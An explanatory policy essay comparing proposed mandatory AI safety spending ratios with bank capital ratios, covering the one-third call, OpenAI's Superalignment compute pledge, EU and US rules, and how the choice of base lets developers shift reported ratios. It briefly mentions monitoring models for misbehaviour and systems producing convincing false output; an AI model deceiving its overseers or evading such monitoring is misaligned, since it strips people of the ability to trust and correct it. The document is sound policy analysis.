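# Mandated safety spending ratios for AI developers, and the comparison with bank capital ratios

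## What has been proposed and what the law now requires

Since 2023, some researchers, companies and policy groups have proposed that developers of advanced artificial intelligence devote a fixed share of their research money or computing power, most often one third, to making their systems safe. A lawmaker considering the idea has to decide whether to require this, and whether anyone outside the company could check that it had complied.

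Such a rule would rest on a fraction, the safety spending ratio. On top goes whatever the developer puts into qualifying safety work, meaning the activities that the rule lets it count. Underneath goes the base, the total of which a share must go to safety. The base might be the research budget, or it might be all of the company's compute, which is the industry's word for the processing capacity of AI chips. (Engineers measure compute in operations or chip-hours, accountants in money.)

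A hypothetical developer that spends $300 million of its $6 billion research budget on qualifying safety research has a ratio of 5%. To reach one third, it could move $1.7 billion over from other research. If it instead raised new money and left its other research alone, it would need $2.55 billion, because every new dollar of safety research also increases the total research budget.

A law that set this ratio would be an input mandate, which is a rule about what a firm must spend or use, regardless of what the spending achieves. A crash-test standard for cars instead requires that the car protect its occupants, however little the manufacturer spends to achieve that. People sometimes compare the safety ratio with the capital ratio in banking law, which is a bank's own funds divided by its assets, but the two are less alike than the shared word "ratio" suggests.

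### The call for one third

The best-known number comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024), which called on "major tech companies and public funders" to put at least one third of their AI research and development budgets into a list of open safety problems and into ethical use. Twenty-five researchers wrote the short paper, among them Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI. They released it in October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, and the journal *Science* published it the following May.

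Bengio and colleagues argued that these problems would not go away as models grew. Developers still had no dependable way to supervise a system that can produce false but convincing output, to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, or to interpret its inner workings. Such problems need dedicated research, but they estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They argued that competition makes the shortage worse, because a developer without good safety methods must either risk building something unsafe or fall behind a rival who will take the risk.

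Bengio and colleagues justified the figure of one third only by saying it would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If a research budget consists only of safety work and capability research (work meant to make models more powerful), a third for safety leaves two thirds for capability, which is twice as much. The two are equal only if another third goes to something else, perhaps product engineering, and they did not state that assumption. They also did not estimate how much more risk a third would remove than a quarter would. The figure is best read as a statement of priority, and a regulator who had to defend it in court would need other grounds.

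The signatories did not ask for a law requiring this spending, either. They "call on" companies and funders to provide it. By contrast, they say regulators "should mandate" whistleblower protections, incident reporting and the registration of key facts about frontier systems (the few most powerful ones), and "can and should require" developers to give outside auditors deep access. Press coverage of the original release made the same distinction. Insurance Journal reported the one third as a share that companies and governments should allocate, and legal liability for harms that a developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented as something that governments should mandate. Citing the paper in support of a statutory ratio therefore goes further than its signatories did.

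The call is easier to act on for public funding than for private developers. A science ministry could direct a third of its AI grants to safety in its next budget without placing a new duty on any company. Bengio and colleagues also suggested prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if somebody develops it. The same fraction would not bind private developers until a legislature had defined its numerator and denominator and given someone the power to inspect the developers' accounts.

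### OpenAI's 20%

One leading developer, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has publicly made a numerical promise of this kind. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to follow human intent, and the team was to find methods that would work for systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to that problem.

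The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Kahn (2024) then reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article in *Fortune*, that the team had never received the promised compute. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told him that it had drawn a far smaller amount from the company's ordinary budget, which management reset every quarter, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. His sources were anonymous, and one disagreed with the others about when the trouble began. OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Leike had already written under his own name that his team was at times "struggling for compute", so the broad account does not depend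 only on anonymous sources.

It is harder to settle whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise had no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or perhaps 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. News outlets also differed on what the 20% was a share of. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described it as a fifth of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date" and referred to the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a much larger quantity.

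The gap between these readings is wide when a company is growing fast. Suppose that the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could deliver one unit of compute a year, and that its total then doubled annually, so that the four years brought 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, or 15 altogether. (The doubling is an illustration and not OpenAI's actual record.)

| Reading of the pledge | Units owed over four years | Share of all compute in those years |
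|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything the company runs | 3.0 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 stock, every year | 0.8 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 stock, every year | 0.2 | 1.3% |

The most generous reading of the promise would require fifteen times as much as the least generous. OpenAI could also technically keep the promise by saving most of the 0.2 units for the final year, which would leave the work with almost nothing until the summer of 2026.

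The numerator changed as well. In July 2024 five US senators wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking whether the company would honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). The letter, too, left out the date. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company would keep its promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). He described the commitment as "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company". In a post included in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024), Altman likewise described it as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company".

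The original text partly supports this. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected "many teams to contribute", so the compute was never reserved for one group, and depriving that group of it does not prove a breach. But the compute was meant for superintelligence alignment. The same announcement said the new team's work was "in addition" to existing work on the safety of current products and on misuse, bias and disinformation. By August 2024 the company was describing a commitment to safety in general, which could include much of what it was already doing.

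The four years run until July 2027. OpenAI did not promise in the announcement to publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023 or how much it has used for alignment since. Without both figures, outsiders cannot calculate the ratio, however they read the commitment. A statute that copied OpenAI's sentence would have the same problems unless it also specified a date for the base, a minimum for each year, the work that counts and a duty to report.

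### Proposals since then

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI research, meaning to control how fast AI systems take over the work of building their successors. The letter did not specify how, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, has since tried to give "pace" a working definition. Under its proposal, analysts would specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risk and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff out of that research and into either spreading existing AI capabilities through the economy or research that makes further automation safer.

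This differs from a spending ratio in two ways. It has no effect until a developer reaches the threshold, and the developer could respond by serving more customers without doing any more safety research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed something closer to a true ratio, a minimum share of compute for safety research that the developer conducts in the open. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers that proposal alongside OpenAI's pledge and the one-third call, and identifies a difficulty common to all three. Outsiders may be able to measure how much compute a developer uses, and a cloud provider can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

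Other proposals would subsidize safety spending instead of requiring it. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, sets out a plan by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, for a 25% tax credit on research into AI security and responsible development. To claim the credit, a developer would have to spend more on such research than in the year before, publish the findings, and maintain a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities. The Treasury and the tax authorities would run the scheme. Haykel cites the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team as a sign that commercial pressure crowds out this kind of work. Haykel also describes the company's 2023 pledge to that team as 20% of its "compute budget", a reading OpenAI rejects.

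In Haykel's worked example, a developer with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research qualifies for $10 million, which he treats as income exempt from tax. At the US federal corporate rate of 21%, that exemption would save the developer about $2.1 million. An ordinary tax credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million, so the size of the incentive depends on which of the two Congress enacted. The scheme also has no base, so a developer that tripled its capability budget and raised its safety spending by 1% would still meet the spending condition for the credit, even though its safety ratio would fall by roughly two thirds.

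### What binds developers today

The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a spending duty. It places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra ones for the most capable models, which it treats as carrying systemic risk. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later by demanding information, seeking access to models or ordering their recall. The Commission released a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary; a provider may show by other means that it meets the Act.

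The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), has signatories assess systemic risk throughout a model's life and keep checking whether their safeguards work. Management must also ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk get staff, money, information and computing power appropriate to the risks of the company's models. This gives a regulator grounds to ask what resources a safety team has, which the senators lacked in 2024. But the Code sets no minimum amount, so a developer that devotes 2% of its resources to safety and one that devotes 30% could both claim that their allocation is appropriate.

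American rules have focused on disclosure and internal control. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state. The most prominent federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

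Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and for misbehaviour during training and use, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. The text does not set a sum of money or a share of compute for any of these four layers. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also leaves open the choice of auditor and testing method, and the companies are to meet regularly to work out common standards.

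The signatories allowed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The steps are controls and audits. If Congress wrote them into law as they stand, an auditor would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards operate as intended, but would have no reason to ask what fraction of the research budget had paid for them.

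## What a bank capital ratio does that a spending ratio does not

Before choosing a percentage, lawmakers have to decide whether they want the rule to make AI disasters less likely or to ensure that a developer can pay for the damage if one happens. Bank capital rules mostly deal with paying for losses, while a safety spending rule deals only with preventing them. Lawmakers who copied the banking design without noticing this difference could promise victims a protection that the rule does not provide.

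### How capital absorbs a loss

Take a bank that has made loans of 100. It borrowed 92 of that money, mostly from depositors, and its owners put in the other 8. The owners' 8 is the bank's equity, which regulators call capital. Dividing it by the loans gives a capital ratio of 8%. Suppose some borrowers then fail to repay.

| | At the start | After a loss of 5 | After a loss of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
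| Loans | 100 | 95 | 91 |
| Debt | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Equity | 8 | 3 | −1 |

After a loss of 5, the bank can still repay its depositors and other lenders in full, and the owners have lost 5 of their 8. A loss of 9 would use up the owners' 8 and leave the bank 1 short of what it owes. Equity is loss-absorbing capital because the owners lose their money before depositors lose any of theirs.

The loss of 5 also lowers the ratio to 3 out of 95, or about 3.2%. To return to 8%, the bank could raise 5 from investors and lend it out. If nobody would invest, it would have to sell 57.5 of its loans to repay debt, which would leave 37.5 of loans and 3 of equity. Regulators who watch the ratio can therefore see that a bank has become weak and step in while it can still pay its debts.

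Capital is money that a bank gets from its owners, and the bank can lend it out. A cash reserve is something the bank owns, and the bank may have borrowed the money in it. People often describe capital as money that a bank must "hold" or "set aside", which Admati and Hellwig (2024) put first in their list of 44 flawed claims about banking, *The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes Continues*.

They give the example of a bank with $97 billion of deposits, $3 billion of equity and a cash reserve of $15 billion. If it loses $4 billion on its loans and other investments, it has $96 billion of assets and owes $97 billion, so it is insolvent despite its cash reserve. With $85 billion of deposits and $15 billion of equity, it would easily survive the same loss.

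The confusion produces bad arguments about cost. After the 2008 financial crisis, the British Bankers' Association claimed that requiring £700 billion more capital would mean £700 billion less lending. Admati and Hellwig answer that the banks could have raised the £700 billion from investors and lent out more than before. (Some economists think they understate the cost of very high requirements. In Law & Liberty's *Simple Banking Rules for a Complex World*, Charles Calomiris favours equity of 10% of assets, against the 20 to 30% that Admati and Hellwig propose, because he expects much higher requirements to restrict credit.)

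Bankers object that capital requirements tie up money they could otherwise lend. But bank capital is "a source of money, not a use of money", as Cochrane (2013) writes in *The Bankers' New Clothes Review*, so a capital ratio governs how a bank funds itself. The objection would be right about a spending ratio, which governs how money is used. A developer that must spend a billion dollars on safety research cannot spend the same billion on anything else.

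### Weights, minimums and buffers

Dividing equity by total assets treats a government bond and a loan to a struggling restaurant as equally risky. International rules therefore also multiply each asset by a weight meant to reflect its risk. These rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors. Its first accord, in 1988, set a ratio of 8% with a few weights. According to the Bank of England's *Constraining discretion in bank regulation*, the accord was partly an attempt to stop a "race to the bottom" between countries.

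Suppose the example bank's 100 now consists of 50 in government bonds (weighted at zero), 40 in mortgages (weighted at 50%), and 10 in business loans (weighted at 100%). Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 20 + 10 = 30. With 8 of equity, its risk-weighted capital ratio is about 27%, although its equity is still only 8% of everything it owns.

Basel III, agreed after the 2008 crisis, raised the minimum for common equity (mainly ordinary shares and retained profits) from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, according to a speech excerpted in Macrosynergy's *How bank regulatory reform has changed macro trading*. Banks also need a buffer of another 2.5%. A bank that uses part of the buffer can keep operating but faces limits on dividends and bonuses, which tighten as its capital shrinks. National regulators can add a further buffer during credit booms, and the largest banks face a surcharge.

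The example bank would need common equity of 7% of its risk-weighted assets of 30, or 2.1. Basel III also sets a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of total assets, without risk weights. That comes to 3, so the leverage ratio is the stricter test for this bank. If all its assets were business loans, the risk-weighted rule would be stricter, because it would require 7.

The weights can also omit a risk. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, owned large amounts of government-backed bonds. Borrowers were unlikely to default on them, but the bonds fell in value when interest rates rose. The Basel III weights do not count the risk of such a fall for bonds that a bank plans to hold to maturity. Admati and Hellwig put the bank's unacknowledged losses at more than 8% of its assets, more than its equity.

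### The two ratios side by side

Both rules set a minimum percentage, but there is little overlap in what the percentages measure.

| | Bank capital ratio | Safety spending ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Owners' funds in the bank on a given day | Money or compute used for safety work over a year |
| Permitted uses | Any lending or investment the bank may lawfully make | Qualifying safety work only |
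| Effect of a large loss on the ratio | It falls | None, unless spending changes |
| Protection after a loss | Owners lose their money before creditors do | None |
| Main purpose | Keeping the firm able to pay | Making harm less likely |

Capital is a stock, measured at a given moment, while spending is a flow, measured over a period. Equity that a bank raised in 2024 still protects depositors in 2026 if losses have not used it up, whereas a developer has by then spent its 2024 safety budget on salaries and computing time.

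A developer with $10 billion of assets and no debt might spend an extra $2 billion on safety research, only for one of its models to later cause $9 billion of damage. If the remaining $8 billion keeps its value, the victims can recover at most $8 billion. Without the extra spending, the developer could have paid them in full. If it had funded the safety research by cutting $2 billion from other research, the amount available to victims would not have changed.

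The research might still have been worth the money, since it might have prevented other accidents or made this one smaller. But a court cannot compensate victims with research findings. Under US accounting rules, companies also generally treat research as an expense in the year they do it, so the spending reduces equity immediately even if its benefits last for decades.

A spending ratio is also a poor warning sign. A bank's capital ratio falls automatically when the bank loses money, but a developer's spending ratio could stay at one third through a series of serious accidents, and could even rise if the developer spent heavily on investigating them. The US medical loss ratio, which sets the share of premiums that health insurers must spend on care and quality improvement, is a closer precedent for a spending ratio.

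### Bank capital, crises and recoveries

Banking data from 1870 to 2015 support this distinction between preventing losses and absorbing them. *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2017) compiles bank balance sheets from 17 advanced economies over that period, which cover a wide range of capital ratios. The average ratio fell from around 30% of assets in the late nineteenth century to less than 10% after the Second World War, and has mostly stayed between 5 and 10% since.

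One study found no sign that countries with better-capitalized banks had fewer systemic crises, meaning episodes in which much of the banking system failed or needed a rescue. Such crises occurred only about 5% of the time. Over the full period, a capital ratio 2 percentage points higher went with a crisis probability about 0.34 percentage points higher, and in the post-war data the capital ratio barely improved predictions of crises. Fast growth in lending was a much better warning. When the ratio of loans to national income grew 2 percentage points a year faster over five years, the probability of a crisis was about 1.6 percentage points higher.

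This does not show that capital causes crises or is useless, because banks with riskier loans may choose to have more equity, or markets may force them to, which would hide a protective effect. Jordà and colleagues tried to allow for this by using banks' past profits to isolate changes in capital that were not responses to risk. They then estimated that more capital makes crises less likely, but the effect was too weak to distinguish from zero. They suspect that neither bankers nor markets notice the danger in a boom, so owners with more money at stake are no more careful than others.

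Bank capital mattered a great deal once a crisis had begun. Jordà and colleagues compared recessions that came with a financial crisis to ordinary recessions. Five years on, income per person was about 9% lower than after an ordinary recession in countries whose banks had entered the crisis with below-average capital, and about 3% lower where banks had above-average capital. Lending also recovered faster in the countries with better-capitalized banks.

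Bank capital would reduce the damage from a crisis even if it never prevented one. A safety spending ratio has no equivalent benefit, so it achieves nothing unless the research lowers the risk of harm.

### The best case for the analogy

The comparison is stronger if it starts from incentives. A bank's owners keep the profits when risky lending goes well, while depositors, other lenders and taxpayers bear part of the loss when it goes badly. Owners therefore prefer less equity than would be good for everyone. Admati and Hellwig justify capital requirements by this difference between equity's cost to bankers and its cost to society.

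AI developers have a similar reason to spend too little on safety. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes them as potentially "judgment-proof", a legal term for a party that cannot pay the full damages it owes. Once the damage exceeds what a developer can pay, further damage costs it nothing.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion could cause a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage, and a $1 billion precaution would cut the yearly chance of that disaster from 2% to 1%. The precaution would lower the expected damage by $10 billion a year. But the developer could pay at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss would fall by only $0.5 billion a year. If it considered only its own finances, it would skip a precaution worth ten times its cost. A law that made it spend the money would correct this if the money went to that precaution.

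Both ratios also require a firm that expands its risky activity to expand what is supposed to make it safer. Under an 8% capital ratio, a bank that adds $100 of loans needs $8 more equity. Under a safety spending ratio of one third, a developer that adds $2 of other research must add $1 of safety research.

This is a good argument for regulating developers, but a weaker one for copying the bank rule. More equity puts more of the owners' money behind every loan, whether or not the regulator knows which loans are bad. A spending ratio does not change what the developer stands to lose. A developer that thought safety research was a waste of money would still think so and would look for the cheapest work that counts, so the regulator would have to judge the work itself.

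Two points favour the spending rule. Jordà and colleagues found little evidence that owners' exposure to losses had restrained banks during booms, so capital's advantage in changing behaviour may be smaller than theory suggests. Some researchers also worry about AI disasters that could kill most or all people. Compensation would be worthless after such a disaster, and the spending rule at least aims to prevent one.

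### What would do the job of capital for AI

The most literal version of a bank capital ratio for AI developers would require them to raise a minimum share of their funding as equity. A developer that had raised most of its money by selling shares would pass easily, but if it caused a disaster, its victims might still get very little. The example bank's remaining 95 of loans are still worth 95 after a loss of 5, whereas a developer's value depends heavily on its models and expected customers, and both could lose most of their value in the same disaster that led victims to sue.

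To serve the same purpose as capital, a developer's assets would have to keep their value after an accident, and the law would have to let victims claim them first. A developer could meet both conditions with a trust fund reserved for victims, or with a guarantee from a bank or insurer. A large bank account would not be enough. The developer might have borrowed the money, as with the $15 billion of cash in Admati and Hellwig's example, and in a bankruptcy its lenders would compete with the victims for it.

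Liability insurance would be simpler where developers can buy it. A law could set a minimum amount of cover, and insurers would have a reason to charge careless developers more. But Friedman doubts that any AI company could pay on its own for a catastrophe the size of Hurricane Katrina or the coronavirus pandemic. He cites estimates of $125 billion for the hurricane's damage and $16 trillion for the pandemic's cost to the United States.

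Friedman proposes making other developers pay what the developer that caused the harm cannot. Each one's share would depend on its risk, which regulators would estimate from figures such as compute, model size and AI revenue. He models the scheme on the state funds that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. In its simplest form, the developer that caused the harm would have to exhaust its own resources before the others owed anything, so that it could not take risks at their expense. The others would then have a reason to watch each other and share safety methods. But Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would have little effect if courts rarely held the first developer liable.

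A legislature could require both safety spending and proof of ability to pay. It should put them in separate provisions with separate amounts, since a developer could meet either requirement and fail the other.

### What drafters can take from banking

The two ratios do different jobs, but bank regulators have decades of experience with making firms report a percentage, and one lesson is to keep the measure simple. *The Dog and the Frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), written by two Bank of England officials, points out that a dog can catch a frisbee without any physics, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. It argues that regulators facing a complicated system may also do better with rules of thumb. According to Mondo Visione's *The Dog And The Frisbee* (2012), simple measures such as the leverage ratio predicted trouble in the financial crisis better than complex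 risk-weighted ones in the officials' tests.

This is consistent with the finding by Jordà and colleagues that simple capital ratios failed to predict crises. A measure can help identify which banks are weakest when a crisis comes without helping to predict when it will come.

A simple measure can create bad incentives. In American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, a bank lobby group complains that the leverage ratio treats all assets as equally risky, from deposits at the central bank to credit card loans. Because the requirement is the same for both, a bank has a reason to choose the riskier asset with the higher return. Grill and Lang tested this on a large sample of EU banks and concluded that the leverage ratio does encourage slightly more risk, but that the additional capital more than makes up for it. A spending ratio would create a similar temptation,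 since a dollar of useless safety research would count as much as a dollar of excellent research, but it would add no capital to offset the effect.

Adding weights to a spending ratio would let developers game it in a different way. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how banks under the Basel rules accumulated assets with low risk weights, so that the official measure left out most of their risks. If an AI law gave some kinds of safety work double credit, developers would have the same reason to move spending into those kinds, or at least to relabel it.

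Bank supervisors can require more capital from a particular bank than the formula does if they think its reported figures understate the danger. Haldane and Madouros recommend relying more on this kind of judgment, with experienced supervisors working from a shorter rulebook. An AI regulator could likewise have the power to raise one developer's minimum spending ratio after an accident or a misleading report, but it would need staff who understood the research well enough to defend the decision.

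Supervisors can also check directly whether banks apply a rule consistently. For the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), they asked 32 large international banks to rate the same hypothetical loans to governments, companies and other banks. The banks mostly agreed about which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky each one was. For 22 of the banks, the differences would have moved a 10% capital ratio by no more than one percentage point. For some outliers, they would have moved it by as much as two points, to 8% or 12%.

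The Committee also looked at the real portfolios of more than 100 banks, and found that up to three quarters of the variation in their average risk weights came from differences in what they owned. The rest came from the practices of banks and supervisors. The banks probably disagreed over the hypothetical loans partly because such borrowers rarely default, which left the banks with little data.

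An AI regulator could run the same exercise before enforcing any ratio. It would give every developer the same list of research projects, with their costs, and ask how much of each counts as safety work. If one developer counted 10% of the total and another 30%, their published ratios would not be comparable, and the regulator could see from their answers which projects the definition needed to classify more clearly.

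## Choosing the base: budget, compute or staff

Two developers that agreed on what counts as safety work could still report very different ratios if they divided that work by different totals. Bengio and colleagues asked for one third of research and development budgets, while OpenAI pledged a share of compute. A developer could meet one of those standards and miss the other by a wide margin, so a drafter has to specify the base as well as the ratio.

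### One lab, five ratios

A hypothetical lab spends $20 billion a year: $8 billion on compute to serve customers, $10 billion on compute for research, and $2 billion on pay for research staff. Its dedicated safety research accounts for $0.6 billion of the compute and $0.3 billion of the pay.

| Base | Size of base ($bn) | Safety share now | Safety spending needed for one third ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
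| Research compute | 10 | 6.0% | 3.3 |
| All compute | 18 | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Research budget (compute and staff) | 12 | 7.5% | 4.0 |
| All spending | 20 | 4.5% | 6.7 |
| Research pay | 2 | 15.0% | 0.7 |

The last column assumes that the lab moves money from other uses, so the base stays the same. All five percentages describe the same safety work, and the lab could truthfully publish any of them.

Requiring one third of all compute is far more demanding than requiring one third of research compute. To comply without cutting the $8 billion of compute that serves its customers, the lab would have to give safety $6 billion of its $10 billion of research compute, or 60%. Under the pay rule, it could comply by hiring about $0.4 billion worth of extra safety researchers without giving them any compute. Its safety researchers already have only $2 of compute for each dollar of their pay, compared with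 about $5.50 for its other researchers. OpenAI's Superalignment team complained of a similar shortage.

### How a developer could shrink the base

A developer can raise its ratio by doing more safety work or by making the base smaller. The next table shows what happens to the lab's ratios in four cases where its own safety work stays exactly the same:

- **Product unit:** the lab reclassifies $2 billion of research compute as product development and counts it with customer service.
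- **Affiliate:** a separate company, outside the rule, takes over $4 billion of the lab's capability training and $0.8 billion of the staff.
- **Cloud partner:** another company runs the lab's models for half of its customers, on its own chips and at its own expense.
- **Contractors:** an outside firm supplies half of the lab's other researchers at the same cost.

| Base | At the start | Product unit | Affiliate | Cloud partner | Contractors |
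|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 6.0% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| All compute | 3.3% | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 3.3% |
| Research budget | 7.5% | 9.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| All spending | 4.5% | 4.5% | 5.9% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
| Research pay | 15.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 26.1% |

A lab could improve its ratio on any base by moving non-safety work to an affiliate, so any version of the rule needs to apply to the whole corporate group. Drafters could borrow the test in accounting rules, which already make a parent company combine its accounts with those of the companies it controls. That test would not cover an affiliate in which the lab owned only a minority stake. To close that gap, the rule would have to count research that others do for the lab's benefit, such as training a model that the lab then licenses.

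The wider bases are hard to game by relabelling, because moving a job from "research" to "product" leaves total compute and total spending unchanged. They are more vulnerable to outsourcing to cloud companies, which is already a normal way to sell AI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, notes that Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service. OpenAI receives some of the revenue but does not control the chips, and its own compute figures presumably leave them out. Including them might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, with 50% as an upper limit. With a 25% increase, safety compute that made up 4% of the original total would make up 3.2% of the new one.

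Chip ownership would also be a poor test, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a competitor. Under an ownership test, that data centre would add to xAI's base while Anthropic used it to train and run models. Epoch AI counts the compute a developer rents or uses, which is closer to what a safety rule is meant to cover.

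### Developers inside larger companies

"All compute" has a reasonably clear meaning at a company that works almost entirely on AI models, but a much less clear one at Google and Meta. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. That half includes outside customers' jobs and business use of Google's own Gemini models. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, shares the other half with internal systems such as those that recommend content.

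A rule that required Google to devote a third of all its AI compute to safety would count chips that outside customers rent for their own purposes. It might require more safety compute than DeepMind's entire research programme uses. A rule that counted only DeepMind's compute would avoid this, but Google would then decide which jobs belong to DeepMind. Even with honest reporting, the boundary would be unclear, since some of Meta's recommendation systems are large models built on the same design as chatbots.

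If the ratio were calculated from a group's total spending on developing general-purpose AI models, a standalone developer and a conglomerate could face roughly equal duties. But somebody would have to separate that spending from the group's other spending. Epoch AI could only guess at the split for Google and Meta, and a regulator relying on public information would do no better.

### What the accounts record

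Total spending is the best-documented base, because auditors already check it. In October 2026 Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a US company must file before selling shares to the public. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), an earlier copy listed operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure.

Before the filing, outsiders had to work from leaks. In a breakdown of costs at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's total 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion by adding reported revenue of $4.5 billion to a reported loss of $5.2 billion. The filing's total is 30% higher, perhaps partly because the reported loss excluded depreciation and some other costs. Epoch AI also could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, so outsiders could not have calculated the research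 budget to use as a base.

A statute that relies on audited accounts must still define the base carefully. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of it came from a change in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. The notes became more valuable because Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss for the company. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the same period. If a statute had defined the base as all costs and charges, it would have included the $72.4 billion, which was eight times the compute bill, even though Anthropic had bought nothing with it. Defining the base as operating expenses would avoid this problem.

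Research compute is harder to find in the accounts. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" shared among research, model development, customers and internal use. The company plans and assesses that pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Pooling makes commercial sense because the same chips can train a model at night and answer customers in the morning, but it means the company's ordinary planning does not produce the figure a research-compute rule would need.

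Gan makes a rough estimate from the filing that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% and then 73%, includes free users and internal use as well as research. If a regulator counted all of it as research compute, every free conversation with Claude would raise the company's safety requirement.

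A drafter might try to avoid the problem by setting a lower percentage of all compute, but the equivalent percentage changes with research's share of compute. Gan cites Epoch AI estimates that research and development made up about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. At the 2024 share, one third of research compute equals 25% of all compute. At the 2025 share, it equals 16.7%, so a law that had fixed 25% of all compute would now require half of the company's research compute.

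### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic has published the most specific figure for any leading developer. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes that developers report how much research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. On compute, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research compute in a sample week in July.

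Anthropic had no ready-made account of the share of its compute that went to safety. Gan notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels for that one week. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability, and called the result conservative for that reason. The true share could be higher if much of Anthropic's research serves both ends, or lower under a law that defines safety work more narrowly than the company does.

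The 6% is safety's share of research compute, and its share of all compute would be smaller. If research took 60% of Anthropic's compute, as Gan reports Epoch AI estimated for 2025, safety's share of the total would be about 3.6%. If research took all of the 73% that did not go to paying customers in early 2026, that share would be about 4.4%. Neither figure is safety's share of the research budget, because both leave out salaries. In the hypothetical lab, including staff raises safety's share from 6% to 7.5%, but Anthropic's staff might be divided differently.

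News reports of the post show how quickly a ratio loses its base. They agree on a second number, 12%, but not on what it measures:

| Report | What the 12% means |
|---|---|
| Soni, for Reuters | Safety's share of the compute used for research that AI carries out itself |
| EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) | The share of all research compute used for AI-driven research, whether on safety or anything else |
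| Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, for Bloomberg | The top of a range of 6 to 12% of "computing resources" that went to "safety monitoring" |

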